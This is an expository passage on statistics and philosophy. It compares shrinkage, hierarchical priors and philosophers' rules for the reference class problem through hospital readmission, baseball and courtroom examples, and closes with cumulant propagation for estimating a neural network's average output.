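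Using only the cases with exactly the same characteristic would leave 55 measurements, too few for the method. Mukhopadhyay and Wang instead use all the cases to estimate how the distribution changes with the characteristic, then adjust the overall distribution to suit the case of interest. This is again a regression, but it predicts the whole distribution as well as its average.

Some purposes don't need such care. In Efron's simulation of 1,500 quantities in two clusters, one cluster could be traffic accidents and the other flood claims. An actuary setting next year's rates for the whole portfolio would still value the large cut in average error. But someone who wants to know about one particular flood claim would not want traffic accidents mixed in.

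### What a large $\tau$ can repair

A defender of partial pooling can reply that the method partly corrects for a badly chosen collection. If the groups have little in common, the estimate of $\tau$ will be large, and each group's estimate will hardly depend on the others. When half the baseball players were entered by their failure rates instead of their batting averages, the formula moved each player's figure only about 6% of the way toward the overall mean.

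The reply works for a collection that is varied throughout, but it is much weaker when a mostly uniform collection contains a distinct subgroup. Suppose 380 of the hospital's 400 narrow classes have true readmission rates around 10%, with a $\tau$ of three points. The other 20 classes are patients on drugs that suppress the immune system, with true rates around 30% and the same $\tau$. Every class has ten records.

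The average over all 400 classes is 11%, and the variance of their true rates is 28, of which 9 comes from differences within the two kinds and 19 from the gap between them. The average sampling variance is 95, so the common specific weight is $28/(28+95)$, or 0.23. A class on the drugs with three readmissions in ten gets an estimate of $0.23\times30\%+0.77\times11\%$, or about 15%, half the typical rate for such classes. The mean squared errors, in squared percentage points, are:

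| Method | 380 ordinary classes | 20 classes on the drugs | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records only | 89 | 209 | 95 |
| All classes pooled, one $\tau$ | 11 | 232 | 22 |
| Each kind pooled separately | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Pooling all the classes reduces the overall error by more than three-quarters, which might satisfy the hospital, but for patients on the drugs it is worse than no pooling. The single $\tau$ is a compromise that suits neither kind of class. The ordinary classes should have a specific weight of 0.09. For the classes on the drugs, the best specific weight would be 0.64 if the target had to be 11%, but they need a different target.

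If the hospital knows who takes the drugs, it can include this as a predictor and get the last row of the table. If only one or two classes take the drugs, their average will be unreliable, but the hospital can shrink it toward the overall average, as it did with nested classes. Someone must still decide that the drugs may matter and the patients' initials do not, and adding a layer to the model only moves this judgement up a level.

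So the objection is correct, but the choice of groups matters less with pooling than the choice of class does under the narrowest-class rule, where it determines the whole prediction. With pooling, the choice determines the target and the weight, and its influence declines as the case's own records accumulate. Forecasters can also test rival collections on data they have set aside. For cases with few records, like the location in the brain, the choice can still change the prediction a great deal.

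### Total accuracy and Roberto Clemente

Pooling well-chosen groups can lower the total error without improving the estimate for every group. But if the classes are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes them in advance, each has the same expected error, which is the expected total divided by the number of classes. A method that lowers the expected total therefore also lowers the expected error for a patient in any one class. A patient who knows of a relevant difference between their class and the others has a reason to object, and the hospital should include that difference in its model.

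The standard example of an exception is the baseball player Roberto Clemente. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats of 1970, and shrinkage toward the average of 18 players reduced this to an estimate of .290, but he hit .346 over his remaining 367 at-bats. In *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, Efron (2010) calls this the "Clemente problem", in which the estimate for a star relies too heavily on the results of less talented players.

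The two predictions were almost equally wrong. Clemente's own average was .054 too high, and the shrunken one was .056 too low. A stronger argument against shrinkage here is that baseball fans already knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was an exceptional hitter. The 18 players were not exchangeable for anyone who knew this, and that person could have shrunk each player's average toward a prediction based on earlier seasons.

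Without that knowledge, nobody could have told that Clemente was the exception. The next three players in the table started at .378, .356 and .333, then hit .298, .276 and .222. For all three, the shrunken average was much closer to the later average than the early one was. A method that treats high early averages as signs of exceptional talent will misjudge players like these, even though it will be right about Clemente.

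### Capping the movement

Efron and Morris pointed out in 1971 that the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the centre of the prior. Their remedy was the *limited-translation estimator*, which shrinks each estimate as usual but caps how far it can move.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* works through an example in which shrinkage can move a player's batting average by at most one standard error, which is about .066 after 45 at-bats. Without the transformation that Efron and Morris used, Clemente's average would shrink from .400 to .294. That is a move of more than .066, so the cap sets his estimate at $.400-.066=.334$. Players whose averages would move by less than .066 keep their ordinary shrunken estimates. The cap reduces the total improvement from shrinkage by only about 10%.

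Efron and Morris tried two caps on their transformed scale, of about 0.92 and 0.68 standard errors:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Full shrinkage | Cap of 0.92 | Cap of 0.68 | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .329 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |

Both caps improved the estimate for Clemente but worsened the estimates for Robinson, who had been lucky, and Munson, who had been unlucky. Compared with full shrinkage, the looser cap reduced the total error over all 18 players by 10%, while the tighter one increased it by 16%. These differences come from a few players, so they are weak evidence for any particular cap.

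The guarantee is more important. With full shrinkage of 18 quantities, the expected squared error for a single one can reach 4.60 times its sampling variance. The tighter cap lowers this maximum to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the savings. The reason is simple. If an estimate always moves by the full 0.68 standard errors in the wrong direction, its squared bias is $0.68^2=0.46$ and its variance is still 1, for a total of 1.46. (The maximum is slightly higher because the cap is not fixed. It widens when the observations lie closer together, and 0.68 is its value for these players.)

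A cap is easy to explain and protects every group, including those that nobody suspected of being exceptional. But it moves a group three standard errors from the rest by the same full amount as one thirty away, although the second is almost certainly a real exception.

### Heavy-tailed priors

A normal prior implies that extreme true values are almost impossible. The estimate moves from the observation toward the average by a fixed fraction of the distance between them, however large that distance is, so even a very extreme observation is treated as partly luck and partly a real difference. A *heavy-tailed prior* gives more probability to rare but genuine exceptions.

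Suppose the hospital estimates the average length of stay for its narrow classes. The normal prior for the true class averages is centred on the overall average of 5 days, with a standard deviation of 1 day. An alternative prior is Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a similar centre but much heavier tails. We scale it so that half of all classes lie within 0.67 days of the overall average under either prior. About one class in 500 million then lies more than six days from the overall average under the normal prior, compared with about one in 150 under the $t$ prior.

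The two priors give these estimates:

| Observed average (days) | Standard error (days) | Estimate with normal prior | Estimate with $t$ prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| 11 | 1 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| 11 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.0 |

For observations near the average, the choice of prior makes almost no difference. For an observation of 11 days with a standard error of 1 day, the normal prior still moves the estimate halfway to the overall average, while the $t$ prior moves it by less than a day. If the class's true average were 5 days, the observation would be six standard errors away by chance, and a much better explanation is that the class is unusual. When the standard error is 3 days, the same observation could easily be due to chance, and both priors move the estimate most of the way to the overall average.

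Tweedie's formula shows how an observation's movement toward the centre depends on the prior's tails. Under a $t$ prior with three degrees of freedom, an observation at a large distance $d$ from the centre moves by about $4\sigma^2/d$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. Under a *Laplace* prior, whose exponential tails are heavier than the normal's but lighter than the $t$'s, the movement levels off at a constant, much as if it were capped. Under a normal prior, the movement keeps growing in proportion to $d$.

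A heavy-tailed prior would have barely changed the estimate for Clemente, because his early average was only about two standard errors above the others, and at that distance the normal and $t$ priors in the table give almost the same result. Forty-five at-bats are too few to identify an exceptional hitter under any prior. Only outside information, such as earlier seasons, could have identified him. The shape of the tail is also hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on the few groups that are far from the rest. With 18 players the forecaster mostly has to assume the shape, but with thousands of groups the data can be a fair guide.

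### Mixture priors

A heavy-tailed prior treats exceptions as the far end of ordinary variation. Sometimes exceptions are a separate kind of group, like the hospital's patient classes on immune-suppressing drugs, and a *mixture prior* can represent this by giving each kind its own distribution and share of the groups. The forecaster calculates the probability that a group belongs to each kind, estimates the group's value under each possibility, and averages the estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

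Suppose the hospital knows that 5% of its classes are on the drugs but has lost the record of which ones. To keep the calculation simple, ignore the differences within each kind, so that the true rate is either 10% or 30%. For a class with three readmissions in ten, the probability of that result is 0.057 at the lower rate and 0.267 at the higher one. The odds that the class is on the drugs are therefore

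$$\frac{0.05\times0.267}{0.95\times0.057}\approx0.24,$$

which is a probability of about 20%. The estimate is $0.8\times10\%+0.2\times30\%$, or 14%. With four readmissions it is 20%, and with five it is 26%. If 30 of 100 patients had returned, the hospital could be practically certain that the class was on the drugs, and the estimate would be 30%.

With only three readmissions in ten, the class is probably still an ordinary one that had bad luck. If the hospital found the missing record, the estimate would rise from 14% to 30%, so a single fact about the kind of class can be more informative than many outcomes.

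A model can allow for exceptional groups without knowing where their true values centre. In Efron's version, most groups follow the main prior, but a small share "opt out" into a very broad one that leaves an observation almost unchanged. Efron applied it to a case with an observed value of 5, higher than 47 of the 50 others. Each case started with a 5% chance of being an exception, and for this one the chance rose only to about 9%. The chance that its true value was above 5 rose from 18% to 21%. These small changes seem right, because ranking fourth of 51 is not very unusual.

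In another common version, called *spike and slab*, most groups have exactly the same value. Efron compared the activity of 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer and estimated that about 94% of the genes had no difference. The method identified 22 genes whose chance of having no difference was 20% or less. Efron notes that the method depends on the strong assumption that the other 6,032 genes are relevant to each one.

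### Penguins among birds

Most birds can fly, but penguins cannot. A forecaster should therefore follow the narrowest-class rule here and use only the rate for penguins. Shrinking that rate toward the rate for birds in general would be an obvious mistake.

Partial pooling can give the same answer, but only with a suitable prior. Suppose 95% of bird species can fly, and the forecaster treats this as equivalent to having already seen 20 birds of each new species, 19 of which flew. After watching ten penguins fail to fly, the forecaster would estimate a $19/30$, or 63%, chance that the next penguin can fly. This estimate is far too high because the prior treats flight as something that varies from bird to bird within a species, as readmission varies from patient to patient.

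In reality, either nearly all healthy adults of a species can fly or none can. The true rates for different species are therefore close to 0 or 1, so the between-group variance is about as large as it can be, while birds of one species hardly differ. A beta prior with the same mean, but worth only a tenth of an observation, has this shape. After one flightless penguin, the weight on the penguin data is $1/1.1$, or 0.91, and the chance that the next penguin can fly is 9%. After ten flightless penguins, that chance is about 1%.

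A forecaster who has seen many other species could learn this prior from them, since almost all would have a rate near 0 or 1. Someone who knows that penguins' wings are flippers does not need the prior, because that person's specific estimate has practically no error. When $\sigma^2$ is zero, the specific weight is exactly 1 for any $\tau$ above zero.

Examples like this make the narrowest-class rule seem obvious because penguins differ so little in their ability to fly, which gives their class a high weight. The ten patients with the blood disorder form an equally specific class, but their outcomes varied. Two readmissions among ten patients are consistent with a wide range of true rates, so the general estimate is still useful.

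## Philosophers' rules when narrowness and precision conflict

Philosophers who study direct inference call the hospital's problem a conflict between narrowness and precision. A forecaster has a precise frequency for a broad class but only an imprecise one for a class inside it. Wallmann (2017), in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference*, gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. If 27.3% of Austrian men smoke and 35.7% of those aged 32 do, a follower of Reichenbach puts the chance that Roland smokes at 35.7%. The choice is difficult when the forecaster knows only that the figure for 32-year-olds lies between 20% and 50%.

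A variant of the hospital example is useful for comparing the main proposals. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were anaemic. The emergency department's totals show that exactly 10% of all patients returned, but not how many of those were anaemic. A clerk has opened the files of ten anaemic patients, picked at random, and found that two had returned. The hospital wants a probability for an anaemic patient whose file the clerk has not opened.

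### Why narrower classes win when the frequencies are exact

The preference for narrower classes is so intuitive that its supporters have seldom argued for it. Thorn defends it on grounds of accuracy in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. The argument applies to forecasters who know the exact frequency in every class they can distinguish.

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast by the outcome. Let $S(r,1)$ be the score for forecasting a probability $r$ when the event happens, and $S(r,0)$ the score when it does not, with higher scores being better. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ can never expect to do better by announcing some other number:

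$$q\,S(q,1)+(1-q)\,S(q,0)\ \ge\ q\,S(r,1)+(1-q)\,S(r,0)\quad\text{for all } q \text{ and } r.$$

Squared error, negated so that higher scores are better, is a proper scoring rule. The expected squared error of announcing $r$ is $q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2$, which equals $(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$ and is smallest at $r=q$.

Now take a class of $N$ people, a fraction $q$ of whom have some attribute. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart has to give them all the same forecast $r$. Thorn calls a policy that meets this condition *principled*, and the condition rules out oracles that simply know who has the attribute. Of the $N$ forecasts, $qN$ score $S(r,1)$ and the rest score $S(r,0)$, so the total is

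$$N\big[q\,S(r,1)+(1-q)\,S(r,0)\big].$$

This is $N$ times the right-hand side of the definition, with the frequency in place of the believed probability. So no forecast can beat $r=q$. Forecasting the broad class's 10% for a narrow class with a frequency of 20% raises the average squared error by $(0.2-0.1)^2=0.01$. Because the result holds in each class separately, a forecaster can't justify a different policy by saying that some classes matter more than others.

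The argument depends on how the forecaster scores error. If the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best forecast for every member of a class with a 20% frequency is zero. Thorn accepts that the argument may not persuade someone who finds such a score attractive. Wallmann adds that the guarantee holds only for the class as a whole, so a forecaster who cares about one member can't rely on it.

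The theorem's main limitation for the hospital is that the best forecast is $q$, the frequency among anaemic patients, which the hospital does not know. Thorn extends the result to forecasters who have a probability for each possible value of $q$. The total score is linear in $q$, so their best forecast is the expected frequency, $E[q]$.

This extension is more favourable to shrinkage than to the narrowest-class rule. A shrunken estimate such as 12.2% is also an expected frequency for the narrow class. The theorem supports making a forecast specific to anaemic patients but does not justify basing it only on their data.

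### Kyburg and Teng's intervals

Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng express the frequency in each reference class as an interval. If one interval lies inside the other, the forecaster uses the shorter one, whichever class it describes. Otherwise the forecaster uses the interval for the narrower class.

Two returns in ten files give a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 55.6%. This interval contains the broad class's rate of 10%, so the hospital should predict 10%. If the clerk opens more files and the rate stays at 20%, the prediction remains 10% up to 9 returns in 45 files. At 10 returns in 50 files, the interval is 10.03% to 33.7%, which no longer contains 10%, so the prediction becomes the whole interval.

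Wallmann objects to this instability. In his example, the interval for the narrow class runs from 20% to 60%. If the broad frequency is 20%, the prediction is 20%, but if it is 19%, the prediction is the whole interval. A cut-off at ten records produced the same kind of jump. Wallmann also objects that the rules treat all the values in an interval alike, although a sample usually supports those in the middle more strongly than those at the ends.

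The statistician Mervyn Stone devised an example in which following Kyburg and Teng's rules leads to a bad bet. The Ace Urn Company orders balls, 51% of them red. For its Taiwan division, we know only that between 1% and 52% of the balls are red. Someone offers us a meal if we correctly guess the colour of a ball from a Taiwanese urn. Since 51% lies between 1% and 52%, red has a probability of 51% under the rules, so they imply that we should guess red. Yet the division's share of red balls could be far below 51% but only slightly above it.

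In an adaptation of this example, Thorn considers a single urn of 100 balls. We inspect it under a light that reveals only which balls are white, and count 49, so at most 51 can be red. Before the inspection, the urn could have had more or fewer red balls than average. Now it can't have more, so 51% is too high.

### Counting subsets

Thorn's own solution calculates an expected frequency for the narrow class from the broad one. It treats the narrow class as one of the broad class's many subsets of the same size, and counts how many of these subsets have each possible frequency.

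In Thorn's example, a company of 100 soldiers includes 25 non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Its command unit has ten members, and either 20% or 30% of them are NCOs. There are $\binom{25}{2}\binom{75}{8}$ ways to form a unit with two NCOs and $\binom{25}{3}\binom{75}{7}$ ways to form one with three. The first number is 51.5% of the total, so the expected frequency is $0.515\times20\%+0.485\times30\%$, or 24.85%. In general, if the broad class has $N$ members, $g$ of whom have the attribute, and the narrow class has $k$ members, the weight on a possible frequency $v_i$ is

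$$p_i=\frac{\binom{g}{v_ik}\binom{N-g}{k-v_ik}}{\sum_j\binom{g}{v_jk}\binom{N-g}{k-v_jk}},\qquad E[q]=\sum_i v_i\,p_i.$$

When nothing is known about the narrow class except its size, its expected frequency equals the frequency in the broad class. The method also improves on Kyburg and Teng's rules in the urn example. Among random sets of 100 balls with at most 51 red, the average share of red balls is about 47%.

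Wallmann's first counterexample varies the company. If the command unit's share of NCOs is either 20% or 40%, the method gives an estimate of 26.6%. Replacing the 40% with 50% lowers the estimate to 24.6%, and replacing it with 60% or 70% lowers the estimate to 21.6% or 20.3%. Wallmann finds it unreasonable that raising one of the two possible values lowers the estimate.

But any bell-shaped prior behaves this way. If frequencies in such units typically lie ten points from 25%, the estimate is 25.4% when the possibilities are 20% and 40%, and 20.1% when they are 20% and 60%. A unit with 60% NCOs would be so unusual that 20% becomes nearly certain.

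Wallmann's diagnosis is more damaging. The frequency in a random subset has a variance of

$$\frac{r(1-r)}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1},$$

where $r$ is the broad frequency. This is the sampling variance of $k$ records, slightly reduced because the broad class is finite. The method therefore assumes that a narrow class differs from the broad one only by the luck of the draw, as if the between-group variance $\tau^2$ of the underlying rates were zero. Among 1,000 patients picked at random from the hospital's 10,000, the readmission rate would typically be within 0.9 points of 10%. Real groups differ much more than this. Wallmann points to smoking in the United States, where rates vary strongly with sex, age, education and poverty.

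For the anaemic patients, the two returns in ten files show only that the frequency is between 0.2% and 99.2%. Nearly all random subsets of 1,000 patients have frequencies in that range, so Thorn's method gives 10.0%. Wallmann notes that the method does not address samples as such, and that its prior would make learning from them almost impossible. In this example, the prior makes it entirely impossible. If the anaemic patients are a random subset, those whose files are unopened are a random selection from all 9,990 patients with unopened files, of whom 998 returned. The prediction is then 9.99%. It would have been 9.91% if all ten opened files had shown a return.

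### Wallmann's natural distribution

Wallmann uses the preference for narrower classes to argue against Thorn's method. The set of anaemic patients belongs to the collection of all subsets of the hospital's patients, but it also belongs to a narrower collection, the subsets that people use as reference classes. People choose these classes because they think the shared feature affects the outcome, and they are often right. The outcome's frequencies in these classes are therefore more spread out than its frequencies in arbitrary subsets. Wallmann calls the distribution of these more spread-out frequencies the *natural distribution* and uses it as a prior.

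If $p_i^*$ is the natural distribution's probability for the frequency $v_i$, and $\ell(D\mid v_i)$ is the probability of the sample $D$ when the frequency is $v_i$, then

$$P(v_i\mid D)=\frac{p_i^*\,\ell(D\mid v_i)}{\sum_j p_j^*\,\ell(D\mid v_j)},\qquad E[q\mid D]=\sum_i v_i\,P(v_i\mid D).$$

This is an ordinary Bayesian posterior mean. Suppose that a third of the classes in use at the hospital have a readmission rate of 5%, half have 10% and a sixth have 20%. This prior has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of five points, the same as in the earlier sections. The calculation for two returns in ten files is:

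| Possible frequency | Prior probability | Probability of 2 in 10 | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.333 | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.500 | 0.194 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.29 |

The expected frequency is 12.2%, the same as the estimate from the normal model.

Wallmann also proposes that data on the narrow class should get more weight than the expectation from the broad class. His formula violates this principle, which makes it a better formula. Here the ten files get a weight of only about 0.22, and the data should get more than half the weight only when there are more than about 36 files.

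### Selecting a class in court

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, considers forecasters with opposing interests. A plaintiff develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the exposure at least doubled her risk. She compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant compares her with smokers. Suppose her risk after the spill was 3 in 1,000, and the background risk is 1 in 1,000 in her chosen class and 2 in 1,000 among smokers. The exposure then tripled her risk relative to the first class but raised it by only half relative to the second, so she can meet the standard only if the first class is used.

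Cheng proposes that the court treat the two classes as rival statistical models and use the one that scores better on a selection criterion. Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best class, but says a court only has to decide which party's proposal is better.

We can use the Akaike criterion to choose between giving the anaemic patients the overall return rate of 10% and giving them their own rate. With two returns in ten files, a separate rate improves the fit by 0.9 on the criterion's scale, less than the penalty of 2 for an extra parameter, so the criterion selects 10%. It also selects 10% at 4 returns in 20, but it selects 20% at 5 in 25. The normal-model estimate rises only from 13.6% to 14.1% between those last two samples.

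| Method | 2 returns in 10 files | 10 returns in 50 files |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemic patients' own rate | 20% | 20% |
| Kyburg and Teng | 10% | 10.03% to 33.7% |
| Thorn | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Akaike criterion | 10% | 20% |
| Wallmann, with the three-value prior | 12.2% | 17.5% |
| Normal-model weight | 12.2% | 15.8% |

The last two rows differ at 50 files although their priors have the same mean and spread. The three-value prior gives no probability to rates between 10% and 20%, so evidence for a rate above 10% moves the estimate most of the way to 20%.

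Selection suits a court that must rule for one party, and a jury can follow it. But neither party's class necessarily gives the best estimate of the plaintiff's background risk. A forecaster can also use the Akaike scores to weight an average of the two models, which gives 13.6% for two returns in ten files. These weights remove the jump, but unlike the normal-model weight, they don't reflect how much such classes usually differ.

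Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng that the Akaike criterion is only one option. Franklin would first identify the features correlated with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them, if that class is large enough. He also describes smoothing methods, which estimate each point on a curve from a weighted average of nearby data. Statisticians set the amount of smoothing by checking how well the curve predicts points they have left out. These methods are closely related to partial pooling, since both give weight to similar cases in proportion to their usefulness.

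When the shared class is too small, Franklin thinks that combining the wider ones is an unsolved problem. His example is Jones, a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, offers a formula for such overlapping classes. If their frequencies are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability is

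$$\frac{r_1r_2}{r_1r_2+(1-r_1)(1-r_2)}.$$

For Jones this gives 50%, which seems reasonable when the two pieces of evidence are equally strong and point in opposite directions. But the formula leaves out the overall rate. If 10% of the hospital's patients return, and so do 10% of the women and 10% of the over-sixties, neither feature appears to matter, yet the formula gives a woman over sixty a 1.2% chance of returning. Dividing the combined odds by the overall odds restores the 10%. This correction assumes that the two features are independent both among patients who return and among those who do not.

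### Williamson's inconsistency

Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that the narrowest-class rule conflicts with standard Bayesianism even when every frequency is exact. On the standard view, all of a person's conditional beliefs come from a single prior probability function. Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough within a year, and 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. The rule seems to give three answers:

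- 17%, if we know only Cheesewright's age
- 97%, if we also know that he has tuberculosis
- 17%, if we know that he does not, since 21-year-olds are then the narrowest class with a known frequency

If $s$ is the probability that Cheesewright has tuberculosis, the first answer has to be the average of the other two:

$$0.17=0.97s+0.17(1-s).$$

This holds only if $s=0$, so we would have to be certain from the start that Cheesewright is free of tuberculosis.

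The last answer is the obvious one to give up. If 1% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, 16.2% of the rest have coughs, because removing a high-risk group lowers the average. Williamson considers this reply and objects that a "mischief maker" could truthfully tell us that some set of features raises the risk of a cough and that Cheesewright lacks at least one of them, which is true of almost anyone. By the same reasoning, his probability of a cough must now be below 17%, but we cannot say how far below, so the rule would hardly ever give a definite number. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) reports that similar problems persist in a more rigorous framework for probabilities about probabilities.

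A hierarchical model avoids the inconsistency because it derives all its estimates from one joint distribution and never requires an estimate to equal the frequency in some class. The mischief maker's remark would lower the estimate by an amount that depends on the prior for such features, and the change should be tiny because the remark is so uninformative. Williamson objects that this reply relies entirely on the prior. Standard Bayesianism permits any prior, so it permits any estimate, including one that ignores the data.

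Williamson (2022), in *Bayesianism from a philosophical perspective and its application to medicine*, presents another conflict with a die whose faces are red or black and which lands red on two-thirds of throws. Someone who knows this, but nothing about a bias toward particular numbers, may give the next throw a 2/3 probability of landing red and a 1/3 probability of landing on five or six. They then learn that only the five and six are red. The known frequency of red is better evidence than a guess about the numbers, so the probability of red should stay near 2/3.

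Let $x$ be the prior probability that the throw is both red and high. The probability that it is neither is $1-\frac23-\frac13+x$, which is also $x$. Given that the throw is either both red and high or neither, the probability of red is therefore $x/(x+x)=1/2$.

This calculation seems to use too little of the evidence. It conditions only on colour and number agreeing on one throw, but the person has learned that they agree on every throw, so two-thirds of all throws must be fives or sixes. A model that includes the die's unknown frequencies can condition on agreement across all throws, and it gives 2/3.

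Williamson proposes replacing the single prior with a separate probability function for each body of evidence, choosing the one closest to uniform that fits the known frequencies or chances. Wallmann illustrates how cautious this can be, using a sample that suggests 25% and an interval from 10% to 40%. The approach selects 40%, the value in the interval nearest to one half. For the ten anaemic patients alone, whose interval runs from 2.5% to 55.6%, it would give 50%. This choice limits the worst possible loss, but at a hospital where few classes have rates near 50%, it would usually be far from the truth.

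### Where a prior can come from

The methods that give the anaemic patients an estimate between 10% and 20% mostly rely on a prior for the frequency in their class, and the philosophers disagree about what could justify one. Thorn's prior comes from counting subsets, so it needs no evidence beyond the broad class. Thorn thinks a forecaster could sometimes generalise from an observed sample instead, but usually can't. Wallmann wants a prior based on experience, but leaves finding it to further research.

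The hospital can supply a prior from its other patient classes. Wallmann suggests collecting the classes that people use and taking the distribution of their frequencies as the prior. This is close to empirical Bayes, but it doesn't subtract the noise from the observed variance. With the hospital's 400 classes of ten records each, a prior with the full observed variance of 115 would put the estimate for the anaemic patients at 15.6% instead of 12.2%.

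Wallmann's idea of using only classes that people have a reason to use also helps in choosing the sibling classes. Doctors single out anaemic patients because they suspect that anaemia affects recovery, so the sibling classes should be patients with other conditions that doctors have suspected of affecting it. Including groups such as patients with the same initials would make $\tau$ look close to zero. The centre of the prior may also shift, because the average rate for suspected conditions may differ from the broad rate. If their average readmission rate is 13%, with the same spread, the estimate for the anaemic patients rises to 14.5%. Sibling classes can reveal this shift, whereas counting subsets always centres the prior on the broad rate.

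If one model predicts 10% for all 990 closed files and another predicts 20%, the outcomes in those files will show that at least one is wrong. Roth and Tolbert generalise this point to models that disagree about a substantial share of a population. The cases on which two such models disagree can be used to refute and improve at least one of them. Two equally well-justified models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about many people, although they can still disagree about one individual.

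Williamson observes that Bayesian philosophers tend to think rationality requires matching one's beliefs to known frequencies, while Bayesian statisticians only permit it. The difference matters less when there are hundreds of sibling classes, because they leave little room for disagreement about the prior. It matters much more for a class with no obvious siblings, such as the Taiwan division of the urn company. The estimate then depends heavily on the assumed spread, and the class has too few records to show which spread is right.

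The other rules also make an assumption about how much frequencies vary among narrow classes. Relying on the broad class alone amounts to assuming that this spread is zero, and relying on the narrow class alone amounts to assuming that it is unlimited. Kyburg and Teng's rules switch from the first assumption to the second when the interval for the narrow class no longer contains the broad class's frequency.

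## Finer and coarser explanations of a neural network

The hospital's two estimates came from counting records, but the same choice can arise when both estimates come from calculation. A neural network is a formula with known numbers in it, so its average behaviour is a definite quantity, though working it out exactly usually takes too much computation. A rough analysis of the formula gives one estimate, and a more detailed analysis gives another.

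### What a heuristic explanation estimates

A *heuristic explanation* is an account of a network's internal workings that gives an unproven numerical estimate of its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, wants such estimates because they might reveal dangerous behaviour that never appears in tests. Its researchers began with *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), one of the most basic kinds of network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026).

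Such a network takes a list of $n$ numbers and passes it through several hidden layers, each with $n$ neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results and applies an *activation function*. The usual choice here is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final set of weighted sums, without the ReLU, gives the outputs. The network's width is $n$, and its depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers.

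Wu and colleagues drew every weight at random, as programmers do before training a network. The task is to estimate the average of each output over random inputs for that particular set of weights. The usual method is to run many random inputs through the network and average the results, which gives a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of inputs. The paper's methods work from the weights without running any inputs.

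A network also belongs to the class of all random networks of the same shape. The average output across that class is zero, because the weights in the last layer are as likely to be negative as positive. Zero is therefore a general estimate for any output of any such network, and analyzing the network's own weights gives a more specific one.

### Cumulant propagation, step by step

*Cumulant propagation* carries summary statistics of the activations from layer to layer. Its order, $K$, is the highest order of statistic that it tracks, so a higher $K$ is a finer analysis. With $K=1$, it keeps each neuron's average over random inputs and a single figure for the typical variance in the layer:

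1. Start with the inputs, which have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, multiply the previous averages by the neuron's weights and add them up. This gives the average of its sum, $m$. For the variance, $s^2$, multiply the previous layer's typical variance by the total of the neuron's squared weights.
3. Treat the sum as a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. Its average after the ReLU is $m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\phi(m/s)$, where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area to its left. A similar formula gives the variance after the ReLU.
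4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, then take the weighted sums of the averages for the outputs.

Step 2 computes the variance as if the neurons were uncorrelated, but two neurons with similar weights tend to be active for the same inputs. With $K=2$, the method therefore keeps the covariance of every pair of neurons. At each ReLU, it multiplies a pair's covariance by each neuron's average ReLU slope. A neuron's average slope is the probability that it is active, because the ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.

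A tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, shows the difference. The two neurons in the first hidden layer compute the sums $x_1$ and $0.6x_1+0.8x_2$, which have a correlation of 0.6. After the ReLU, each has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A single neuron in the second hidden layer subtracts the second activation from the first and applies the ReLU again. Its activation is the network's output.

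The difference between the two activations averages zero. With $K=1$, its variance is $0.341+0.341=0.682$. With $K=2$, the covariance between the activations is $0.5\times0.5\times0.6=0.15$, and the variance of the difference falls to $0.682-0.30=0.382$. A normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ has an average of $0.399s$ after the ReLU, so the estimates are 0.33 with $K=1$ and 0.25 with $K=2$. The exact answer is 0.18.

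Part of the remaining error comes from the covariance, which is actually 0.18. A larger part comes from assuming a bell curve. For 35% of inputs, both neurons in the first layer are inactive and the difference is exactly zero, which no bell curve can represent. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of activations, so by the central limit theorem its distribution is usually much closer to a bell curve.

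A first-order *cumulant* is an average, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including the joint lopsidedness of three different neurons, and fourth-order ones measure, among other things, how heavy the tails are. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a bell curve, so the higher orders measure departures from one. In the tiny network, the difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so it is not lopsided, and the fourth order is the first that can reflect the spike at zero.

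Each third-order cumulant involves three neurons and each fourth-order cumulant involves four, so at a width of 256, a full table for $K=4$ would have more than four billion entries. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that gives the same answers with about $1/n$ of the computation.

### Where a higher order helps, and where it doesn't

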